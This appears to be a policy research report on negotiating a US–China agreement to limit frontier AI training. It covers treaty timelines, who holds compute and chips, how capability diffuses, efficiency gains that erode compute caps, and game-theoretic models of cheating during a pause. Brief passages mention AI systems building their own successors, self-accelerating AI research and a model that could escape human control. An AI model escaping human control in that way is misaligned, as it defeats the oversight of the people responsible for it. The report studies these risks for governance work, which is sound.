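Countries do not always ratify the agreements they sign. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 128 arms control agreements in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and measured the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. The gap had no statistically significant link to whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral, how many verification mechanisms it had, or whether it had rules for handling disputes. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

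The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so its results are preliminary. The sample also includes the Iran nuclear deal, which has a gap of 100 percent because its negotiators designed it as a political commitment that nobody would ratify.

The measure makes bilateral and multilateral agreements hard to compare. A bilateral treaty can only have a gap of 0, 50 or 100 percent, and a gap of 50 or 100 percent normally keeps it from taking effect. The multilateral Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales between countries, is in force despite a gap of 25 percent in the database. The gap also does not measure how long ratification took, so the result is compatible with the earlier finding that the US–Soviet agreements took effect sooner after signature than the multilateral treaties did.

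Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that domestic politics explains the gap better than treaty design. They base this on earlier research and individual cases, such as the US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, because their own data do not measure domestic politics. They also note that a long wait leaves more time for governments to change. If they are right, limiting an AI agreement to two parties would do little to secure the Senate's consent.

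### How far the results apply to AI

Nearly all the evidence on numbers comes from trade and EU lawmaking, and the same factor can work differently in security talks. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, built a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements because systematic evidence was so scarce. The dataset records how long the talks took, who made the first proposal and how many states negotiated. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used 168 agreements to test several explanations for delay, including the number of parties. She doesn't say in the abstract whether the number of parties mattered, but she reports that when an international organization made the first proposal, security negotiations took longer and other negotiations took less time.

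If the source of a proposal can have opposite effects in security and trade, the number of parties might also matter more in one than in the other. According to the earlier theory, it could matter more in security because one cheat does more damage to an arms agreement than to a trade agreement, or less because verification can delay an agreement for years even between two rivals.

Trade also suits quick bargaining. Governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements and reuse wording from them, and negotiators can offset a loss in one industry with a gain in another. If talks fail, WTO members can fall back on the organization's rules. Two rivals discussing limits on AI would have much more to hide, and they would have no existing rules like these to fall back on.

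The other major problem is that failed negotiations are missing from the data. Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments had signed and reported to the WTO. Suppose ten two-party negotiations begin and nine succeed after two years, while ten twenty-party negotiations begin and three succeed after three years. A study of completed agreements would find that larger groups take one year longer, but it would miss the more important difference that seven of the ten large negotiations failed and only one of the small ones did.

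Survival models such as Cox's can include unfinished talks by counting how long they have lasted so far, but researchers first have to find them. Governments announce the start of talks more readily than their failure, and some talks never formally end. Leaving these cases out probably understates how much having more parties slows agreement, at least if large groups fail more often.

The same omission distorts trends over time, because talks that began shortly before a study ended can appear in its data only if they finished quickly. Lechner and Wüthrich found that negotiations were about 4 percent shorter for each later year in their data, but some of that decline may come from this effect rather than from faster diplomacy. They did correct for one kind of selection by first modeling which countries start talks. Countries whose earlier agreements resembled each other were more likely to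 do so. That correction does not account for talks that ended without a deal.

These studies suggest that if the United States and China both wanted an AI agreement, adding a few more countries would probably slow it down, and adding twenty could slow it down a great deal. They provide much less evidence about how long talks between the two countries alone would take.

### A forecast of four years

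One AI governance researcher tried to answer that second question in 2023. The forecast was about an agreement between the United States and China, possibly with other countries, to regulate the training of AI models to prevent a catastrophe. The researcher assumed that political elites and the public in both countries had become so alarmed that extreme measures were possible, and that advocates were pushing hard for an agreement. Under those conditions, the researcher gave a 40 percent chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. If they did, the researcher's best guess was that they would sign a text four years after the alarm began, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years.

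The estimate began with the average time that five groups of past agreements had taken.

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean years | What the years measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic nuclear agreements | 10% | 3.4 | Formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer states | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
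| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The researcher lowered it to four, mainly because frightened leaders would have a strong reason to hurry. The last two rows, which use Simonelli's data, show no speed advantage for two parties. On average, the multilateral agreements took slightly less time than the bilateral nuclear ones, even though they were timed from an earlier point.

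The average depends heavily on the safeguards agreements, under which states without nuclear weapons accept international inspections. Without them, it would fall to about 3.3 years. They are also the only group measured until entry into force, and states with no nuclear program had little reason to rush. Still, there is a case for keeping them because they are one of the few large sets of agreements about inspecting a civilian technology. The last row is a subset of the one above it, which makes the evidence look more varied than it is. The researcher acknowledged this overlap and tried to allow for it by judgment.

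A second researcher, who used the forecast in a separate 2023 analysis, initially expected an agreement within one to two years of the alarm, because governments might agree on the principle first and settle the details later. But this researcher adopted the four-year figure because the first researcher had studied the question more thoroughly. The second researcher added that full oversight could take another six to twelve months to set up. If the alarm came in January 2027, governments would sign in January 2031 under the four-year estimate, or between January 2029 and January 2035 under the two-to-eight-year interval. All these dates fall after the end of 2028, by which time Jack Clark thinks an AI system will probably have built its own successor.

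## How few states and companies are at the AI frontier?

Only two states, the United States and China, host companies at or near the AI frontier. As of late November 2026, a deal among the companies would need roughly five to twelve of them. A deal between the two states would need at least three more governments if it relied on chip suppliers for enforcement.

The table counts the states and companies at the frontier in four ways. For companies, it uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores AI models on a wide range of tests.

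| Who counts as being at the frontier | Count | Names | Seats at the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that host a frontier developer | 2 | United States, China | 2 |
| Companies with a model within 18 points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index | At least 5 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot AI | 5 to 12 |
| Owners of the largest computing clusters | 6 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | 6, or 8 with the main renters |
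| States that control an indispensable step in making advanced chips | 4 | United States, Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea | 5 with China |

### One leading state, and a second close behind

Only the United States is at the frontier if that means having the most capable model. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its Capabilities Index since 2023 was American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and 14 at most, which is close enough to count China too. No third country is near them. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, as of August 2026. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but an American company owns it.

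If China fell far enough behind, the United States might not need an international agreement for a while. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it could then control frontier development through domestic regulation, as long as export controls preserved its lead and nobody stole its models. McGuire, a former White House official who led policy on AI and China, thinks tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he wants to use the longer lead as leverage for a later agreement with China, not as a substitute for one.

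### Shares of computing power

The two countries are much further apart in computing power than in the quality of their models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States accounts for 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 and China for about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch published these estimates in October 2026, based on customs and production records. The American share of new supply is also growing. It was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

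The remaining 18 percent or so went to other countries, which together received more than China did. Some of those chips belong to American cloud companies that build data centers abroad, but a limit that applied only to chips in the United States and China would still miss nearly a fifth of the total.

China's share is hard to measure because some of its chips arrive illegally and some of the computing power its companies use is in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total.

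ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. That would be 16 percent of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but ChinaTalk is confident in its figure only to within a factor of ten. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on where large clusters were located in May 2025, put China's share at 15 percent and the United States' share at about three-quarters.

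### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published estimates of the gap differ a great deal, partly because some are in months and others in test scores.

| Measure | Date | Gap between US and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| US government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
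| LiveBench | October 2026 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 18 points (65 against 47) |

Researchers measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British institute, which also assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, found only a slightly smaller gap for the leading Chinese open-weight models.

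The gap looks much smaller in percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found a similar gap on the LiveBench tests, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. When the best models all do well on a test, their scores bunch together, and a few points can represent months of progress.

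Less than two months after the LiveBench comparison, the Artificial Analysis index showed a wide gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Several American companies had released stronger models that autumn. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

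Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI finds that it is, while The Decoder interprets the Artificial Analysis scores up to May as showing a steady gap. The British institute found that the gap had narrowed from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence found that it had shrunk from 15 percent in early 2026. Tom's Hardware expects it to grow to as much as nine months, citing new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defenses against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

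The estimates in months are more useful for planning an agreement because they can be compared with the length of a negotiation. Recent estimates range from four to eight months. If the gap stayed in that range, Chinese companies would reach today's American level well before the end of a negotiation that took 30 months, as SALT I did.

### Five companies or twelve

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI and Meta also ranked above every Chinese company. The 18-point cutoff in the first table is the smallest that includes a Chinese company. With a smaller cutoff, the leading companies would all be American, and a deal among them would leave China out.

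A wider cutoff quickly adds companies, most of them Chinese. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. One plausible list of twelve starts with the four American companies above and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now owned by SpaceX). It adds five Chinese developers that Tom's Hardware treats as frontier labs: Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The last two are ByteDance, which has one of the best video generators, and the food-delivery company Meituan.

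Any such list would soon be out of date. Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which by the end of that month was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Low prices also attract users there, so a popular model is not necessarily a highly capable one. Still, an agreement among companies that named its parties could miss a new developer like Meituan. An agreement that applied to any developer above a set level of computing power or capability would not have to be renegotiated each time a new company appeared.

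Data on computing power give some support for the shorter list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
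| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates total about 6.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. Limits on these five would therefore cover much of the computing power available for frontier training, but they would leave out Chinese developers that have used far less computing power to produce models a few months behind the leaders.

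Talks among five companies could conclude faster than talks among twelve. If Moser and Rose's estimate for trade talks applied to companies, talks among five would be about 56 percent as likely to conclude at any given moment as talks between two, and talks among twelve would be about 32 percent as likely. These figures are only a rough guide because the estimate is based on talks between governments.

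### Who owns the largest clusters

The companies that train the best models often do not own the computers they use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest sites Epoch tracked in November.

| Site | Power for computing | Owner of the computers | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | SpaceX | SpaceXAI and companies that rent from it |
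| Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts | Oracle | OpenAI |

The order of the first two is uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Epoch ranks Colossus 2 first when it compares sites by computing capacity instead of power. Google, Microsoft and Meta bring the number of owners to six, because each has also had the world's largest site at some point since August 2024, according to Epoch. Microsoft is building a 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin, due in 2028, that would be the largest of all.

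Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. No Chinese owner has nearly as much computing power as the leading American companies. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 7 percent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

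A deal among companies could therefore include the owners of computing power as well as the developers, since an owner can see how much a customer rents and can cut that customer off. Adding Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX to the five companies in the first table would make nine parties.

However, counting only the largest clusters could make a limit seem easier to enforce than it would be. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government trying to cheat would split a training run across many smaller sites, perhaps with around 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centers, which would involve far more owners. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips, because few companies make them and hidden data centers may be hard to find.

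### Who controls the chips

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in a few places. American firms, led by Nvidia, dominate design, with 85 percent of the market according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks as one of three critical inputs, along with TSMC's wafers and packaging. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are the main suppliers of this memory, although Micron, an American company, also makes it.

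"Indispensable" applies only to the best chips. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* noted in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China. But China cannot yet make advanced chips well or in large numbers. ASML does not sell it extreme ultraviolet machines. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only about 26 percent of the advanced chips made by China's main foundry are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

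If Washington and Beijing wanted chip suppliers to enforce a deal, they would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, for five governments in all. MacroPolo also counts five countries in the supply chain's critical path, and adding Japan, which makes other chipmaking equipment, would bring the total to six. Taiwan would be unusually difficult to include, because China claims it as its own territory and would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty with it as a state. The negotiators might have to bring in TSMC through a separate arrangement.

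### Governments owned the warheads

The governments that signed the nuclear treaties owned the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held most of the world's stockpile, and when they agreed to cut it, each could order its armed forces to comply. A US–China deal on frontier training would also have two parties, but private companies own nearly all the systems it would limit. Washington would have to impose the terms on about five developers and the cloud companies that supply them, and Beijing on dozens of developers that compete fiercely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the chips it attributes to China were sold to companies based there, which does not mean the government owns them.

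These companies also sell their systems around the world. OpenAI serves about a billion users, and in 2025 it divided its computing power roughly evenly between those services and research, including training. Nuclear warheads had no paying customers, so retiring them cost no company any sales. An AI company that stopped training new models could keep selling its current ones, but it would risk losing customers to any rival that kept training. Inspection would also be complicated because the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that each group could still serve users but not take part in a large training run.

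The two rivals also depend on each other more than the superpowers did. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, but Chinese AI companies buy American chips, rent them through the cloud and get them from smugglers. He expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. The US government can therefore slow Chinese AI development without an agreement, which gives it bargaining power but may make it less willing to accept limits on its own companies.

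## Does the spread of AI capability shorten the life of a two-power deal?

The spread of AI capability probably does shorten the life of a two-power deal. Other developers could keep advancing while the two leaders paused, and a fixed limit on training runs would restrain less each year as training became cheaper. In 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. But catching up with a leader that has paused may take much longer, because followers advance partly by copying the leader's new work.

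### How capability spreads

Of the ways AI capability spreads, open-weight release is the easiest to measure. A developer publishes a model's trained parameters, called weights, and anyone can download and run the model. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap was six months.

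The four-to-seven-month lag that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 applies only to cyber skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it performed like a model released nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its own findings, includes newer results.

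| What the test measured | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

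The true gap may be somewhat larger because, as Epoch AI notes, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even so, Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

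Open-weight release is also permanent. As AISI points out, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, ban a user or stop people from removing its safeguards. A US–China deal could still prevent much of the future spread through open weights, since Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models in these tests, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

Another route is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that this cuts the computing needed several-fold. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1 to another model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works less well for small models. On GPQA, a test of difficult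 science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

Leaders can make this kind of copying harder by offering their strongest models only to selected customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun sharing information to detect such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

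Ideas spread when researchers change jobs, talk to each other or work out a rival's methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But higher pay also draws researchers to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. A freeze could weaken that pull, because researchers who wanted to keep working on frontier models would have a reason to move to a country outside the deal.

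Theft could erase a lead almost at once. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open-weight models are easy to copy because they take up only about one terabyte. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A thief who copied a closed model would skip the research and the training. Returning the model would not solve the problem, because no government could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy.

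Apart from theft, these routes probably do not let a follower match a leader with ten times as much computing power. Epoch AI concludes this partly because leaders can also copy followers, and partly because a follower that instantly learned a leader's methods would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. A third country could download a strong model within months but take much longer to train a better one.

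Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how long the second step might take in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years." This is a judgment, and they and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a global halt. If the estimate is right, and the two powers stopped training when talks began, the next actor could catch up before they signed if the talks took as long as SALT I. If the two powers kept training until they signed, the couple of years would start at signing.

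### How fast training gets cheaper

Better algorithms help all developers, including those with no access to a leader's model or staff, by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers disagree widely about how quickly this happens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the computing needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, while Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much models improved when the training budget stayed the same, and its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale.

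Suppose two powers negotiate for 30 months, or 2.5 years. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16. The table applies the same calculation to faster rates. Its starting point is a training run of 10^26 computing operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs in the safety report, on an assumed 100,000 chips.

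| Efficiency gain per year | Reduction over 30 months | Operations needed after 30 months | Chips needed after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16 times | 6.4 × 10^24 | 6,400 |
| 6 times | 88 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 16 times | 1,024 times | 9.8 × 10^22 | 98 |

A treaty that limited only large training runs would therefore weaken in two ways. Its parties could obey the limit and still build better models. If they capped training at 10^26 operations when the talks opened, a run at that cap 30 months later would produce as capable a model as a run 16 to 1,024 times larger would have at the start. Developers outside the treaty could also reach today's frontier with far fewer chips, which would be harder for inspectors to find.

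The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap. It bans training above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. The next table shows how long it would take for the training compute of a model that now needs 10^26 operations to fall below each threshold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Falls below the ban | Falls below the monitoring line |
|---|---|---|
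| 3 times | 50 months | 101 months |
| 6 times | 31 months | 62 months |
| 16 times | 20 months | 40 months |

At the middle rate, about a month after the 30-month talks ended, a developer could train today's frontier model without breaking the ban. The developer would still need approval for another two and a half years.

These calculations assume steady progress, but progress may come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the Transformer, which modern language models use. A treaty might therefore go several years with little change and then suddenly need revision.

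The gains also depend on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the improvement could be only 20-fold for very small training runs. Developers limited to small clusters may therefore benefit less from new algorithms than the largest companies have.

A cap might also slow the search for better algorithms. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, including tests of whether a new method still works at larger scale. If a treaty prevented the largest tests, extrapolating from past rates of algorithmic progress could overstate future gains.

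AI models that do research themselves could have the opposite effect. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) modeled whether such research could make AI progress accelerate with no more chips or human researchers, and it did in 49 percent of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency gains, for which existing estimates differed by a factor of ten. The model does not account for a shortage of computing for training or experiments slowing progress, so it does not describe a world with a training cap. It does show why a treaty might also need to cover how companies use the models they already have.

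### Why the limits must tighten

A cap on training compute would keep restraining the same capability only if it fell as quickly as efficiency improved. Over five years, it would have to fall 243-fold if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about a million-fold if efficiency improved sixteenfold a year. Each reduction would bring smaller training runs and smaller clusters under inspection. Barnett warns that compute limits would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model.

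Negotiators could write a schedule of reductions into the treaty, but they would have to guess the rate. If the cap fell sixfold a year and efficiency improved sixteenfold a year, the cap would be almost 12 times too loose after 30 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the cap would be nearly six times stricter than necessary.

Regular reviews would be more accurate, but each would be a new negotiation, so having few parties would remain an advantage after the agreement was signed. Scher and colleagues propose that a council, initially made up of the United States and China, govern the agreement, and argue that it can respond fastest if few parties have to approve changes. But either of the two parties could block a reduction, and one that had found a better algorithm would have a reason to do so.

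Governments could instead try to slow the efficiency gains. Barnett thinks they would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and so few people may be able to advance the frontier that a secret program would attract notice by recruiting them. But governments would have trouble proving that they had no classified program, and researchers could move to countries that did not cooperate. A ban on publishing new methods would be simpler, though it would also hide useful safety research unless the treaty exempted it.

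### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

A two-power deal could also become harder for the two powers to enforce against each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model to examine the response window, the time one country has to act after the other secretly begins to break an agreement.

The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

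A simple version shows the effect. Suppose the gap is 100 points. The follower's own research closes 3.3 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of whatever remains. The follower starts by gaining about 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But it gains only 10 points a month once the gap has fallen to 50, and fewer than 5 once it has fallen to 10. The whole catch-up takes about 12 months. In general, catch-up time is

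ln(1 + dG/a) / d months,

where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the amount the follower's own research closes each month, and d is the share that diffusion closes.

However, the 12 months are an assumption. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In his full model, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured.

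Gan then supposes that both countries pause for 36 months but keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that cheats later in the pause has more computing power and catches up sooner. Better monitoring could still deter cheating, but at a rising cost.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
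|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The last two columns come from a version of the prisoners' dilemma. Before monitoring costs, each country receives 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time. A cheater that is caught in time ends up in a race and receives 1.0. Cheating therefore has no expected advantage over complying when the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

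As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent. Neither country will accept a monitoring burden above 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead of racing. In the main example, the burden reaches that limit after 18.9 months, when the window is down to 6.9 months. Different assumptions change the date considerably.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
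|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

At half the monitoring cost, the example ends at month 31.8 only because the pause is due to finish before a cheater could catch up. Lower costs would also make a deal possible between countries with equal computing power. The results support developing cheap inspection methods early, as Baker recommends. They also suggest limiting new chips along with training, because growth in computing power during the pause shrinks the window.

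The model has only two players, and Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. When he used the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario he borrowed from, cooperation could be sustained only from month 6.1 to 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart its program even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

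Two other assumptions matter. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which many governments would find unacceptable. In the model, being overtaken during the pause counts as a decisive loss, but if the leader stayed paused for the full 36 months and then restarted, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

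### Could the leaders slow the followers?

Diffusion fades when the frontier is frozen, which is a good reason to think a deal could outlast the measured lags. A third country can catch up with a frozen frontier by copying, but it has to do its own research to go further. By the simple formula, a country that was two years behind and relied on diffusion for 80 percent of its progress would need about four years to catch up. If none of its progress came from diffusion, it would need only two. Growing computing power and better algorithms would shorten both times, and open-weight models and published research would remain available to copy.

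In Gan's model, chip controls and limits on publishing add only a few months to the 12 months the follower takes to catch up.

| Measure | Follower's catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 |
| Cut the speed of its own research by 25 percent | 13.5 |
| Halve the rate of diffusion | 14.9 |

Chip controls correspond roughly to the second and third rows, and better security for models and algorithms to the last. Gan does not estimate what these measures would cost or whether governments could achieve them. The gains might be larger against a third country that imported all its chips, because the leaders could deny it most of the computing power it needed.

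A late follower may also matter less than a leader, because by the time it reaches a given capability, others have had time to study the risks and prepare defenses. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as a short period in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools. The two powers could also restart their own programs if a newcomer came close, and their greater computing power would probably keep them ahead.

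This reply is stronger for some agreements than for others. A weaker third country need not end a deal meant to keep either power from gaining a military advantage over the other. But if the deal is meant to prevent anyone from building a model that could escape human control, it matters little who builds one first, and restarting to stay ahead would defeat the purpose. Such a deal would last only until the first outsider could build the model, unless the two powers persuaded or forced that outsider to stop.

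## What can third states do to a two-power deal, and how are they brought in?

Third states have rarely ended a two-power arms deal alone, but they have given the parties reasons to delay or leave one. The United States and the Soviet Union responded several times by agreeing on a text between themselves and then negotiating it with other states. The second step typically took about a year, but some of the most important states joined decades later, and a few never joined.

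### How outsiders weakened nuclear deals

France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, and both went on to test in the atmosphere. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. France stopped in 1974. The original parties stayed in the treaty anyway. They were far ahead of both countries and could still test underground, so the French and Chinese tests put them at little disadvantage.

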